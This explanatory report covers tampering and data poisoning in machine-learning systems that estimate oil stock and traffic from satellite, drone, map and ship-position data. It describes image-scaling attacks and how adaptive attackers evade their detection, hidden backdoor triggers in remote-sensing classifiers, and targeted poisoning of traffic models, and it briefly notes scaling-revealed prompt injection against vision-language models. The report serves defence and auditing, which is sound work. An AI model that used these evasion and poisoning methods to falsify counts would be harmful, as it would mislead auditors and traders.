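# Detecting tampered and poisoned geospatial data in AI for logistics and inventory

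## How stock and shipments are measured from maps, images and positions

Geospatial data is data tied to places on Earth, including images taken from above, digital maps, and reports of where a ship or lorry is. Companies, commodity traders, auditors and armed forces use it to count or measure things they cannot easily inspect in person, such as the oil in a foreign port. Machine-learning models do much of this counting and measuring. They learn from examples that people have labelled, such as storage tanks and their shadows, and then find the same things in new data. People rely on the resulting figures to trade, sign off accounts or send out lorries. Corrupted data can produce wrong figures that still look plausible.

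Overhead images come from satellites, aircraft and drones, and their most developed commercial use is probably monitoring oil storage. The French analytics company Kayrros uses an algorithm and images from Sentinel-1, a pair of European radar satellites, to monitor oil tanks at more than 500 sites, according to the European Space Agency's *Copernicus Sentinel-1 helps monitor oil industry activity*. Other analysts count cars outside shops to help estimate sales, and threat analysts have used this practice to illustrate what corrupted data could do.

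Routing software treats each road on a digital map as a line with a length, a speed and a permitted direction, so if a bridge is missing from the map, it sends lorries on a longer route. Volunteers edit one widely used map, OpenStreetMap, in batches called changesets, and some of those edits are false. In stock measurement, maps also determine which sites get counted, so a tank farm missing from the list of sites is left out of every later total. When Collins and Hung (2018), in *Using Satellite Data to Crack the Great Wall of Secrecy*, calculated the cost of monitoring China's oil stocks from space, they started with a list of refineries and storage sites and their coordinates. They drew a zone of 10 km around each refinery and 5 km around each storage site, which gave them 76,228 square kilometres to photograph.

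Position reports for ships come mostly from the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A ship's transmitter broadcasts its identity and position by radio to receivers on shore and on satellites. Kayrros tracks tankers this way to estimate oil imports and exports. AIS is vulnerable because the ship itself supplies the information. A crew can switch the transmitter off, and some ships broadcast false positions. Schuler (2026), in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*, reported in October that the data company Kpler has responded by buying daily satellite images from Airbus to find vessels that drop out of ordinary tracking.

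### Reading a tank from its shadows

Large crude oil tanks often have a floating roof that rises and falls with the oil, so the oil level can be inferred from above. When the tank is nearly empty, the roof sits deep inside and the rim casts a wide crescent of shadow onto it. In *Data and analytics house of the year, Asia* (2019), the marketing director of Orbital Insight, a US analytics company, explained that "the bigger the shadow the lower the volume."

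The arithmetic is short. The sun's height in the sky sets the length of every shadow: an edge that stands a height *h* above a flat surface casts a shadow of *h* divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation. The rim stands above the floating roof by the empty part of the tank, and above the ground by the tank's whole height. Dividing the inner shadow by the outer one cancels the sun out:

empty fraction = inner shadow ÷ outer shadow

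fill = 1 − (inner shadow ÷ outer shadow)

If a tank's inner shadow is 6 m long and its outer shadow is 15 m, the tank is 40% empty (6/15 = 0.4) and 60% full. With a capacity of 500,000 barrels, it contains 300,000. These shadow lengths equal the true heights when the sun is at 45 degrees. At 30 degrees, the shadows lengthen to about 10.4 m and 26 m, but their ratio is the same, so the tank still measures 60% full.

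Kaleem, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Points, Not Pixels*, show that the ratio also holds when the camera is slanted, because the slant changes both measurements in the same proportion. The ratio requires an outer shadow that falls on open ground, which a fair number of tanks lack. They tested it on computer-rendered tanks whose fill they knew exactly. Using a model that marks the edges of the shadows as points, they could estimate the fill of about three quarters of the tanks, with an average error of 1.6 percentage points. With a model that colours in the shadow pixel by pixel, the average error was 9.5 points.

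A common alternative uses only the inner shadow, along with the sun's elevation and the size of a pixel on the ground, and assumes that the camera pointed straight down. Kaleem and colleagues found an average error of 2.3 percentage points when the camera pointed nearly straight down, and 14.3 points when it viewed the tank from 60 to 65 degrees above the horizon. On a 500,000-barrel tank, 14.3 points is 71,500 barrels. A formula that accounted for the camera angle reduced the error to 1.3 points on the same slanted views. A high sun also increases the error because it shrinks the shadow. When the sun was more than 70 degrees above the horizon, even the corrected formula was off by more than two points on 47% of tanks.

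Tampering with a small part of an image can shift a stock estimate. The same researchers used US government aerial photographs with pixels 0.6 m wide, so the 6 m shadow above is only ten pixels across. An error of one pixel changes the estimate by four percentage points, or 20,000 barrels.

Public evidence doesn't establish how well these methods work on real tanks. The researchers ran their model on 6,558 tanks in real photographs, and about half of the results passed internal consistency checks, but the photographs come without fill levels to compare the results against. A proper test would need the operators' own gauge readings for the moment each picture was taken. Without those readings, it is hard to tell an altered image from an ordinary bad estimate.

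### The radar version

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud, unlike optical cameras, which need daylight and a clear sky. A SAR satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, combining many of them along its path to get fine detail.

Villamil Lopez and Stilla (2021), in *Monitoring of Oil Tank Filling with Spaceborne SAR using Coherent Scatterers*, describe how to read a tank this way. Corners send a radar pulse straight back, and a floating-roof tank has three useful ones: where the outer wall meets the ground, where it meets a maintenance walkway near the top, and where the inner wall meets the floating roof. Each shows up as a bright semicircle. The radar looks from the side, so a high point is nearer to the satellite than a low point directly beneath it. Its echo comes back sooner and lands in the image closer to the satellite's side.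 Radar specialists call this shift layover, and it gives the height directly:

height = shift ÷ cosine of the radar's angle from the vertical

For the tank with a 15 m wall and its roof at 9 m, the top of the wall shifts by 10 m and the roof by 6 m at 48.1 degrees, the angle of one of the paper's images. Dividing 6 by 10 again shows that the tank is 60% full. Because the walkway sits slightly below the true rim, the method tends to slightly understate the tank's height, which affects the estimate of its capacity but not of the roof's height.

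Radar can show the size of a fixed-roof tank but not how full it is. Neither shadows nor radar echoes help measure stock in underground caverns.

### What the oil services claim, and who relies on them

Several companies sell these measurements. Ursa Space, an American provider, uses only radar. Its undated page *Oil Storage Product Undergoes Big Expansion*, which appears to be from 2021, reports a 0.99 correlation between the company's oil storage figures and official ones for Cushing, Oklahoma, the storage hub where the main US oil futures contract is settled. *An inside look at SAR-based measurements*, by Craig on the same site, reports 0.98 since June 2019. Ursa's selling point is speed, since it delivers its figures on Monday and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes on Wednesday.

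These are the provider's own claims, and a correlation shows only whether two series rise and fall together. A service that reported exactly 10% too little oil every week would still have a correlation of 1. Cushing is also the easy case, because it has an official figure to compare and calibrate estimates against.

China's oil stocks are the hardest to measure and the ones customers care about most. Collins and Hung noted that in parts of 2017 Orbital Insight's total for Chinese crude was more than three times the figure from Xinhua, the state news agency, a difference of over 500 million barrels. Xinhua counted only commercial tanks, which may explain some of the gap. The Chinese government still publishes no regular stock data, so official bodies elsewhere rely on private services. World Ports' *Where are the oil barrels?* reports that the International Energy Agency, citing Kayrros, put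 the rise in Chinese stocks between April and August 2025 at 110 million barrels. EIA's *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026) lists Kayrros, Kpler and Vortexa among the sources for its estimate of nearly 1.4 billion barrels in China at the end of 2025.

Kpler's *Bucking the trend* puts China's onshore crude at 1,217 million barrels in mid-March 2026, well over 100 million below the EIA's December figure, although the EIA thought China had kept adding oil between those dates. The two figures may not cover the same sites. Still, competent analysts can differ by this much when nobody has tampered with the data, and a forger who changed the total by a few million barrels would stay well within that margin.

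### Auditors and armed forces

The international auditing standard ISA 501 requires auditors to attend the stock count when the stock is material to the accounts, unless attendance is impractical. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, accepts in *Considerations for remote inventory audit testing* that evidence gathered remotely may sometimes replace attendance.

Auditors have measured stock from the air in at least one well-documented case. The accounting firm PwC flew a drone over the coal heap at Aberthaw, a Welsh power station owned by the energy company RWE, and announced the result in January 2019. Software matched common points in more than 300 drone photographs to build a three-dimensional model of the heap. PwC (2019) reported that it could value the coal to better than 99% accuracy. According to Burridge's *Ready for take off*, the old method of climbing the heap with a satellite-positioning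 pole and measuring at more than 1,200 points took about four hours, while the drone took 30 minutes. But this was a trial, and RWE's formal year-end accounts still relied on the pole measurements.

By 2022 the firm considered the method established, though PwC's *Drones in audit* (2022) acknowledged that it was "far from the norm". The auditor's drone flies while the client makes its own count, and the auditor compares the two volumes, so a client who doctored its drone data would have to explain the gap.

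PwC has also used satellite images in a real audit, though to measure a crop rather than stored goods. PwC's *Technology* page describes how its auditors commissioned satellite images of 30 sites in Colombia, Mozambique and Chile belonging to Westfalia Fruit, an avocado grower. An AI tool estimated what share of the land was planted, with radar filling in where cloud hid the farms. The auditors then checked the AI's results by assessing the same images by hand. This is a sensible way to test the AI, but it would not detect a false image, which would mislead the auditors too. The protection against false images came from the auditors ordering the images themselves.

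Armed forces have published less, and no defence logistics body seems to have documented a stock count made from drone or satellite images. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American military, has publicly shown technology closer to that of ordinary warehouses. The agency's *DLA showcases tech to modernize military logistics* covers a January 2026 demonstration of laser scanning from backpacks and a pilot scheme that counts stock by radio tags. A vendor-sponsored Federal News Network article, *New warehouse management system helps DLA track materials, ship them to warfighters*, includes drones among the agency's tools but does not document a count made with them.

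### From sensor to decision

OTAM, a project described on ESA's applications site, is a fair example of a working system. Its developers mapped the location and shape of each tank in the core tank farms. They measured changes in stock from radar images, using a model trained on known fill levels. Then they compared the totals for each tank farm with pipeline data and AIS cargo movements, and delivered the results to oil traders and analysts. Most systems of this kind go through roughly the same stages, and someone can change the data at each one.

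| Stage | What happens, for an oil tank | Where someone could change the data |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A satellite or drone records the site | The scene itself; a fake image that poses as a recording |
| Processing | Software turns the raw signal into an image with a place, a time and angles | The pixels, or the place, time and angles |
| Storage | Suppliers and analysts keep images, maps and AIS records | Any stored file |
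| Labelling | People mark tanks and shadows and enter known fill levels | The marks or the fill levels |
| Training | A model learns from the labelled examples | The set of examples, or the model itself |
| Prediction | The finished model marks rims and shadows in a new image | The new image |
| Estimate | A formula and a list of tanks turn the marks into barrels | The list, a tank's capacity, the sun angle |
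| Decision | A trader or an auditor acts on the total | The total, on its way to the reader |

Routine reference data, such as tank capacities, deserves as much suspicion as the other data. If someone changes the listed capacity of a 500,000-barrel tank to 550,000, the system will report 330,000 barrels instead of 300,000 when the tank is 60% full, even if the model reads the fill level correctly. A fake-image detector would not catch this because every image is genuine.

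The stages also differ in how long the damage lasts. Changing one new image spoils one reading, while changing the training examples can spoil every reading until somebody retrains the model.

Access can also come from inside a company. Kieseberg, Kaltenriner and Gallistl point out that drones taking stock in smaller firms' warehouses must work with old and often poorly secured software. They add that many employees have to reconfigure the drones whenever the layout changes, and that workers can interfere with them through carelessness or malice.

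The main defence the services describe is comparison with independent data. OTAM's check against cargo tracking could catch a false tank reading, unless the same person had also falsified the ship positions. But the check uses totals for a whole tank farm, so one altered tank may go unnoticed because the sources normally differ somewhat.

### Tampering, poisoning, backdoors, evasion and honest error

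*Tampering*, the broadest of these terms, means any deliberate, unauthorised change to data used to train or run a model. For example, an employee tampers with data by replacing this week's image of a tank farm with last month's.

*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly. The standard reference, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attacker who inserts or modifies some of the training examples. If the attacker relabels a few hundred half-empty tanks as nearly full, the model will tend to overstate stocks.

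A *backdoor*, which some sources call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern or object, the *trigger*, is present. A model with a backdoor might read every tank correctly except those with a certain painted mark beside them, which it reads as full. Vassilev and colleagues stress that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. Ordinary testing also tends to miss backdoors because a trigger this rare does not appear in the test images. Attackers commonly plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but an attacker who controls the model can do it directly.

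*Evasion* changes the input to a trained model without altering its training. Collins and Hung considered whether China might paint the roofs of its tanks in patterns that confuse software built to measure shadows. No one would have to alter the image file, since the photograph would accurately show the painted roof. They thought radar could defeat the paint because it measures the roof's actual movement. A dome over the floating roof would be harder to defeat, and they estimated that one would cost $1 million to $1.2 million for a large tank, or close to $60 million for the 52 tanks at a single reserve site near Shanghai.

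*Honest error* involves no attacker. In spring 2026, Chinese oil stocks seemed to grow while imports fell steeply, and Kpler offered several innocent explanations. One was that China had moved oil from underground caverns, which Kpler can only estimate, into floating-roof tanks, which it can observe. Kpler would then see the tanks fill but miss the caverns emptying, so its total would rise even though the real total had not. A system that looks for tampering has to handle such errors, because they can look just like fraud on a chart.

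Three properties of data are easy to run together here. *Integrity* means that the data has not changed since a given moment. *Authenticity* means that it comes from the source and the recording it claims to come from. *Accuracy* means that it matches the world. Consider a *synthetic image*, one made wholly or partly by a generative model, which someone uploads to an archive as a satellite photograph. If nobody touches the file afterwards, its integrity since the upload is perfect, and it is still a fake. The photograph of the painted roof has both integrity and authenticity and leads to an inaccurate count. *Provenance*, the record of where data came from and what was done to it, helps with integrity and authenticity and does little for accuracy. (In Vassilev and colleagues an "integrity violation" is something else again: an attack that makes a model produce the outputs the attacker wants.)

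### How researchers score attacks and detectors

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacked model produces the result the attacker wanted. If a tester shows a model 200 images of half-empty tanks with the trigger added, and it classifies 180 of them as full, the success rate is 90%. The tester also needs to know how often the model classifies the same tanks as full without the trigger. If it does so for 20 of the 200, some of the apparent success is ordinary error. When the model estimates a fill level, its output is a number rather than a category, so the tester must also decide how far off a reading has to be for the attack to count as a success.

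Most detectors score how suspicious each image is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean images that trigger an alarm. Some detectors also attempt *localisation*, which means marking the altered pixels.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random tampered item scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three tampered images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The tampered image scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one tampered and one clean image, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92. The curve plots the share of tampered items caught against the false-positive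 rate as the threshold changes.

A user still has to choose one threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, this detector catches two of the three tampered images and flags no clean ones. At 0.35, it catches all three and flags one clean image in four.

Even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the people who check the alarms. If an archive of 10,000 images contains ten that have been tampered with, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean images will raise about 109 alarms. An analyst would have to check about eleven clean images for every altered one found.

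## Threat analyses of how corrupted data would change a count

A threat analysis works out on paper how someone could attack a system, what they would gain and what would stop them. In the one closest to stock counting, from April 2021, researchers at the Finnish security company F-Secure studied an imagined service that counts cars in satellite images of shop car parks. They call their attacks theoretical and did not try them on a working system, but they argue that the same reasoning applies to other counts made from images, such as ships passing through a strait.

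In this scenario, a service provider trains the model and sells access to it. A business analyst uses the counts to estimate a shop's sales and, from those, the retailer's share price. The retailer has no part in the service but is affected by it. Two groups of outsiders have a reason to interfere: the provider's competitors, who want its service to look unreliable, and the retailer's competitors.

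An attacker might want the counts to be wrong everywhere, which would make the service useless, or only at chosen places, such as one retailer's shops. F-Secure describes how an attacker could achieve each goal and proposes countermeasures.

| Route | To make counts wrong everywhere | To make them wrong at chosen places | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that change when resized | Plant them among the training images | Alter new images of those places | Compare the image before and after resizing; resize with a safer method; rebuild suspect pixels from their neighbours |
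| Images with faint distortions that mislead the model | Not considered | Alter new images of those places | Include such images in training and testing |
| A tampered ready-made model that the provider builds on | Supply one with poor accuracy | Supply one with a backdoor that reacts to a logo or a printed patch | Test each new model on realistic data; compare models built from different starting points |
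| Tampered software | Slip an altered package into the training system | Make the altered code react to certain coordinates | Check signatures and checksums; keep vetted copies in-house |

The best evidence is for the software route, which has the least to do with machine learning. F-Secure cites security researchers who showed in February 2021 that at least 35 large technology companies could be tricked into installing an outsider's package in place of their own.

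Testing a new model on realistic data should work well against gross inaccuracy. *AutoDetect* (2025), which deals with poisoned object detectors for military use, likewise says that thorough testing would reveal a detector that failed completely on one class of object. A small loss of accuracy or a backdoor is easier to miss. Comparing several models is a better defence against backdoors, as long as the models don't share a poisoned source.

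### Images that change when they shrink

Many image models accept only one small input size, so software shrinks each picture to fit. In F-Secure's example, a picture of a full car park shrinks from 2048 × 1294 pixels to 256 × 162, about eightfold in each direction. The simplest shrinking method keeps one pixel from each block of 64. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels, fewer than 2% of the total, can decide what the small picture shows. In the example, the car park still looks full at full size, apart from a faint grid of grey dots, but appears half empty in the small version.

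People label training images at full size, so a labeller would mark every car. The model would then train on the small version, where many of those marks sit on bare tarmac. F-Secure concludes only that the model would lose accuracy, but the model would probably overcount, because it would learn that empty spaces can be cars. A properly trained model shown the same picture would undercount, because the cars would be missing from the small version.

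The proposed check enlarges the shrunken picture and compares it with the original. Suppose a block of 64 pixels shows a white car roof with a brightness of 200, and the attacker darkens the pixel that survives shrinking to 60, the shade of tarmac. Enlarging the shrunken picture gives 64 pixels of 60 where the original has 63 pixels of 200. An untouched block would come back as 200. A resizing method that averages all 64 pixels is safer because it gives 197.8, so the roof stays white.

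How well the check works depends on how the two pictures are compared and how much the attacker changed. F-Secure suggests comparing colour histograms, which count the pixels of each shade, along with a short fingerprint of the picture's appearance. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found histograms unsuitable, but detected attacks with 99.9% accuracy by combining other measures. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023), histograms reached 98.9% accuracy when the attack replaced the whole picture. When it altered only a small patch, accuracy fell to 50.4%, about the same as guessing, because half the test pictures were clean. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel did no better. The patch covered less than 0.5% of the shrunken picture, so the unchanged remainder masked the difference.

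That is a problem for counting. The check might well catch a large change, such as emptying half a car park, but removing three cars or lengthening one tank's shadow is much closer to the small patch. Histograms are also weak because an attacker can adjust the hidden picture until its histogram roughly matches the original's, as *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) demonstrated.

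A better test for small changes looks for the grid of altered pixels. The surviving pixels are evenly spaced, so altering them leaves regular peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows the repeating patterns that make up a picture. Quiring and colleagues detected small patches this way with 89.8% accuracy and about 1% false alarms. But when they simulated an attacker who knew about the test and suppressed the peaks, detection was no better than guessing, and the hidden patch worked as well as before. They recommend using both kinds of test.

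Preventing the attack may be easier than detecting it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) recommends shrinking pictures in several steps, or smoothing them as they shrink. This protects the count but doesn't reveal tampering, which an auditor would want to know about.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found in November that shrinking an image can still reveal hidden written instructions to current models that read images and text, though mainly when the shrinking is drastic. Tank measurement is probably less exposed than car counting from whole scenes, because a system that measures shadows can't shrink its images that far. An eightfold reduction would leave a ten-pixel-wide shadow little more than one pixel wide.

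### Moving a traffic model towards a chosen target

Traffic services learn from journeys that phones and vehicles report, and anyone who can report a journey can report a false one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, study an attacker who wants more than general inaccuracy. This attacker has a particular faulty model in mind and looks for a small change to the training data that will produce it:

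choose *x* to minimise *G*(*x*) = |*S*(*x*) − *y*\*|²

subject to |*x* − *x̄*| ≤ *δ*, with *x* physically plausible

Here *x̄* is the clean data, *x* is the altered data, and *S*(*x*) is the model that training produces from *x*. The attacker wants the model *y*\*, and *δ* limits the changes so that nobody notices them. The problem has two levels because each candidate change to the data requires retraining the model.

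Suppose a very simple model averages the travel times reported by ten vehicles. The average is 50 seconds, and an attacker wants to raise it to 52. If each report can change by up to 5 seconds without looking odd, the attacker only needs to add 5 seconds to four of them.

Real traffic models must also stay within limits, such as a plausible rate at which a queue clears. When a model reaches a limit, its response to further changes in the data can have a kink, where the usual method of following a slope fails. Wang and colleagues instead use one-sided slopes, which still exist at a kink. Their procedure finds the most influential data point, shifts it slightly, retrains the model and repeats.

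They prove that each step reduces the remaining distance by at least a fixed proportion. If the target can be reached exactly, then after *k* steps

*G*(*x*ₖ) ≤ (1 − *σ*/*L*)ᵏ × *G*(*x̄*)

where *σ* is a lower bound on how sharply *G* curves and *L* is an upper bound. If *σ*/*L* is 0.1, 22 steps bring the squared distance below a tenth of its starting value.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The attacker must know all the training data and the model. Training must have a single solution, at least locally, and that solution can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data (Lipschitz continuity). Some permitted change to the data must produce the target model exactly. Finally, *G* must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction.

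The paper treats this last condition, strong convexity, as met because *G* is a squared distance, but that reason seems insufficient. A strongly convex function has only one lowest point, but in the travel-time example any four of the ten vehicles would do. The paper's test also uses a support vector machine, a model that separates two groups with a boundary, and small movements of points far from the boundary don't affect it. So the proof doesn't strictly cover the test, and the test's results have to be judged without it.

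Wang and colleagues used recorded journeys on a US motorway. Their model predicted lane changes from a vehicle's sideways speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and it gave the gap nearly twice as much weight. They tried to make the two weights equal and succeeded after slightly changing four data points. They report how far the model's decision boundary moved, but not how many lane changes the poisoned model then got wrong.

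In the group's earlier paper, *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked a method that estimates the queue at a traffic light by fitting a line to vehicles' delays. Changing the data for vehicles at the front or back of the queue had the most effect. In a simulated junction whose signals relied on the false queue lengths, total delay rose by 8% on average in medium traffic and 15% in heavy traffic, but did not change in light traffic, when no queue formed. Three existing methods for dealing with outliers or poisoned data failed to identify the altered points. In another test, the attack changed six data points in a model that tells cars from lorries, and common anomaly detectors missed them too.

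Independent data seems to help detect attacks. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* reports that a simple anomaly detector caught attacks on queue estimates once it could use secure data from roadside equipment.

These results apply more directly to delivery times than to stock. Neither traffic paper extends the method to neural networks, which do much of the object detection in overhead images. The method's closest counterpart in stock measurement would be a simple fitted formula that converts image readings into barrels.

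### One tank, one site and a thousand tanks

Whether a false reading matters depends on the total it is added to. The 500,000-barrel tank from the background section has an inner shadow of 6 m and an outer shadow of 15 m, so it is estimated to be 60% full. If someone makes the inner shadow measure 9 m, a difference of five pixels in the aerial photographs described in that section, the tank appears 40% full and the estimate falls from 300,000 barrels to 200,000.

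The table compares this loss with ordinary measurement error, assuming identical tanks. Kaleem and colleagues measured an average error of 1.6 points on rendered tanks, which is 8,000 barrels per tank. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 10,000 barrels. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of a total grows only with the square root of the number of tanks.

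| What is measured | True stock (barrels) | Reported stock | Change | Ordinary error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | 300,000 | 200,000 | −33% | 10,000 |
| A site with 4 tanks | 1,200,000 | 1,100,000 | −8.3% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 tanks | 300,000,000 | 299,900,000 | −0.03% | about 316,000 |

For an auditor of the four-tank site, the missing 100,000 barrels are a twelfth of the stock and five times the ordinary error. They are worth $7 million at an assumed price of $70 a barrel. A trader who follows the 1,000-tank total would never notice that they were missing and would lose nothing as a result.

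A poisoned model reverses the pattern. If it reads every tank one percentage point too low, the estimate for each tank falls by 5,000 barrels, which is well within ordinary error. The estimate for the four-tank site falls by 20,000, which is still unremarkable, but the 1,000-tank total falls by 5 million, about 16 times its ordinary error. The two goals F-Secure describes therefore threaten different customers, because errors at chosen places mostly hurt auditors, while a slight general bias mostly hurts people who trade on totals.

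A false reading for one tank and a general bias across many tanks also call for different checks. An auditor can have a suspect tank gauged by hand, but finding a general bias requires comparing many readings with gauge measurements. Across 100 tanks, the standard deviation of the average error is 1,000 barrels, so a bias of 5,000 would stand out clearly. This assumes that the method has no shared error of its own, but a wrong camera angle or sun angle can push many readings in the same direction without an attacker.

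### Access, knowledge and motive

F-Secure rates the difficulty of poisoning by resized images as low, because an attacker only has to publish the images and wait for somebody to train on them. That rating is plausible for a provider that collects public pictures, but much less so for one that buys images directly from a satellite operator and labels them itself, because an outsider would have to break in. An attacker would need similar access to alter the new images of a chosen site.

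Crowdsourced data is easier for attackers to reach. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (2020) describes attacks that could scale to hundreds or even thousands of fake users, but discusses only their feasibility. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) notes that an attacker can sometimes see everyone else's contributions because they are public, and when they aren't, might bribe contributors or steal their passwords.

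The resizing attack requires little knowledge, because the attacker needs only the shrinking method and the final size, and there are few common choices of either. The traffic attacks require complete knowledge of the data and the model. Wang and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that this may be unrealistic in many cases, but defend the assumption as a way to find the worst case. An insider could have that knowledge, but may also be able to change a tank's listed capacity without using any mathematics.

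F-Secure's account of motive needs adjusting for stock audits. It describes the site's owner as someone the counts affect and competitors as the potential attackers. In an audit, the owner is an obvious suspect, because overstated stock can make a company look richer than it is, and the owner controls the site and may supply the data. A trader who wanted to move the oil price would have a harder job, because a false reading for one tank would barely change the total.

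None of these analyses estimates how likely an attack is. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Wang, Wang and Ban propose scoring risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, but they knew of only one study that had assessed the risk of such attacks on transport.

### The nearest thing to a full test

No published study seems to have carried an attack through a real stock-counting system, from the altered data to the reported total. The closest is *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which tested printed patterns designed to hide real cars from a detector that the researchers had trained and knew completely. They laid the patterns on car roofs or on the ground around a car, then photographed the scenes from above. One site was a car park with about 400 spaces, which they filmed from a drone at 60 m.

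The detector gives each possible car a confidence score, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as detections. Cars in the car park scored above 0.9 without patterns, but two of them scored 0.315 and 0.396 with patterns on their roofs, so a count would have missed them. In a full car park of 400 cars, the count would fall to 398. Lowering it by a tenth would take 40 patterned cars, which anyone looking at the picture could notice.

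The result may not carry over to satellites. The roof pattern measured about 1.2 by 0.8 m, or roughly four pixels by three in an image with 30 cm pixels. The strips for the ground were 20 cm wide, less than one pixel. If a satellite photographs a site every week, the disguise must also work in changing light and weather. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) began to study this problem with purely digital experiments. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that vehicle disguises work less well the easier they are to make.

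## Laboratory experiments with poisoned training images

In a poisoning experiment, researchers alter part of a training set, train a model on it, and test the model on clean images and on images that contain the trigger. The attacker needs the model to make errors on images with the trigger but work on clean ones, because a customer will not use a new model that fails on clean images.

Most of these attacks change labels as well as pictures. Suppose an attacker adds a white square, the trigger, to 50 pictures of tank farms and relabels them as tennis courts. All the other tank pictures in the training set are labeled "storage tanks", so the square is the only feature that predicts the wrong label, and the model learns to associate it with tennis courts. This is a dirty-label attack. A clean-label attack keeps the labels correct, which makes the poisoned pictures harder for a person to spot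 but also makes the model less likely to learn the trigger.

Dirty-label backdoors work almost perfectly on very simple pictures. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested them on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The triggers worked in 96.7% to 100% of attempts, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Wrong labels without a trigger visibly damaged the models. Results on overhead images have been much less consistent.

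### Scenes, pixels and hidden buildings

*Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, Lin and Runfola, 2022) describes what seems to be the first backdoor test on models for satellite images. The trigger was a white square 25 pixels wide. The test used two image sets, one of roads and another, UC Merced, of American aerial photographs sorted into 21 kinds of scene, including storage tanks, parking lots and harbours. The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending strongly on which classes the attacker tried to confuse, so a stock-monitoring service could learn little about tank farms from a test on harbours. Two defences that examine the activity inside a trained model, Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse, were generally ineffective.

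If a service uses such a model to find sites, a successful attack could drop a tank farm from its list.

A white square is easy to see. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, hid the trigger in an image's low frequencies, which are its broad areas of light and colour. A wavelet transform separates these from fine detail such as edges and textures. The researchers mixed the low frequencies of a trigger picture into those of each picture they poisoned:

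new low frequencies = 0.6 × the picture's own + 0.4 × the trigger's

They then restored the picture's own fine detail, so the result looks like the same scene in a slightly different style. They also changed each poisoned picture's label to the next class on the list. If the class numbering follows the paper's alphabetical list, they relabeled storage tanks as tennis courts.

The researchers poisoned 30% of the training images. The table gives their results for ResNet18, a common neural network for classifying images, on UC Merced and on AID, a larger set of Google Earth images with 30 kinds of scene.

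| Image set | Training images | Trigger | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images (unpoisoned → poisoned model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 1,050 | White square | 45% | 95.7% → 83.7% |
| UC Merced | 1,050 | Hidden | 73% | 95.7% → 92.2% |
| AID | 5,000 | White square | 94% | 94.7% → 93.1% |
| AID | 5,000 | Hidden | 96% | 94.7% → 91.7% |

Dräger and colleagues also attacked models that label every pixel, using aerial photographs of the German town of Vaihingen and satellite images of Zurich. With the hidden trigger, these models mislabeled 85% to 90% of pixels. With the white square, the figure was only 9% to 42%, and even that probably overstates the attack's effect, because the researchers counted every wrong label on a triggered image as a success, including mistakes that an unpoisoned model would make anyway. At the low end of that range, the attack may have had no effect.

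An error across a whole image would be easy to notice. On the Vaihingen photographs, the poisoned model labelled paved ground as cars, so a car count based on that map would be obviously wrong. A backdoor that lengthened the shadow in one tank would be more useful to a fraudster, but the researchers did not test an attack that precise, or any defence.

*Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023) assumes a much less powerful attacker, who cannot change the labels and can only place objects where a satellite will photograph them. The model detects whether a satellite image of Shanghai contains a building, and was trained on 3,650 images from SpaceNet, a public collection. The researchers digitally added patches to training images without buildings, hoping the model would learn that a patch means "no building". They then added patches to roofs in the test images.

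The attack mostly failed. The researchers tried two kinds of patch, each with 1%, 10%, 15% and 30% of the training images poisoned. In seven of the eight tests, accuracy on the patched images stayed between 96% and 101% of normal. In the eighth, with 1% poisoned, it fell to 89% of normal, or about 83% of images judged correctly instead of 93%. The same kind of patch had almost no effect at 10%, so the drop may have been chance. Accuracy on clean images was 95% to 98% of normal in all eight tests.

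Lanier and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failure. The model may not have been accurate enough to learn a trigger well, the patches may have varied too much from image to image, or the model may not have learned the patches because they appeared only where there was no building. The last reason seems the most convincing, since it is the general weakness of clean-label attacks. The labels were true, so the model could predict them from the empty ground without using the patches. If the attack had worked, it could have hidden a warehouse from a service that searches for new storage sites.

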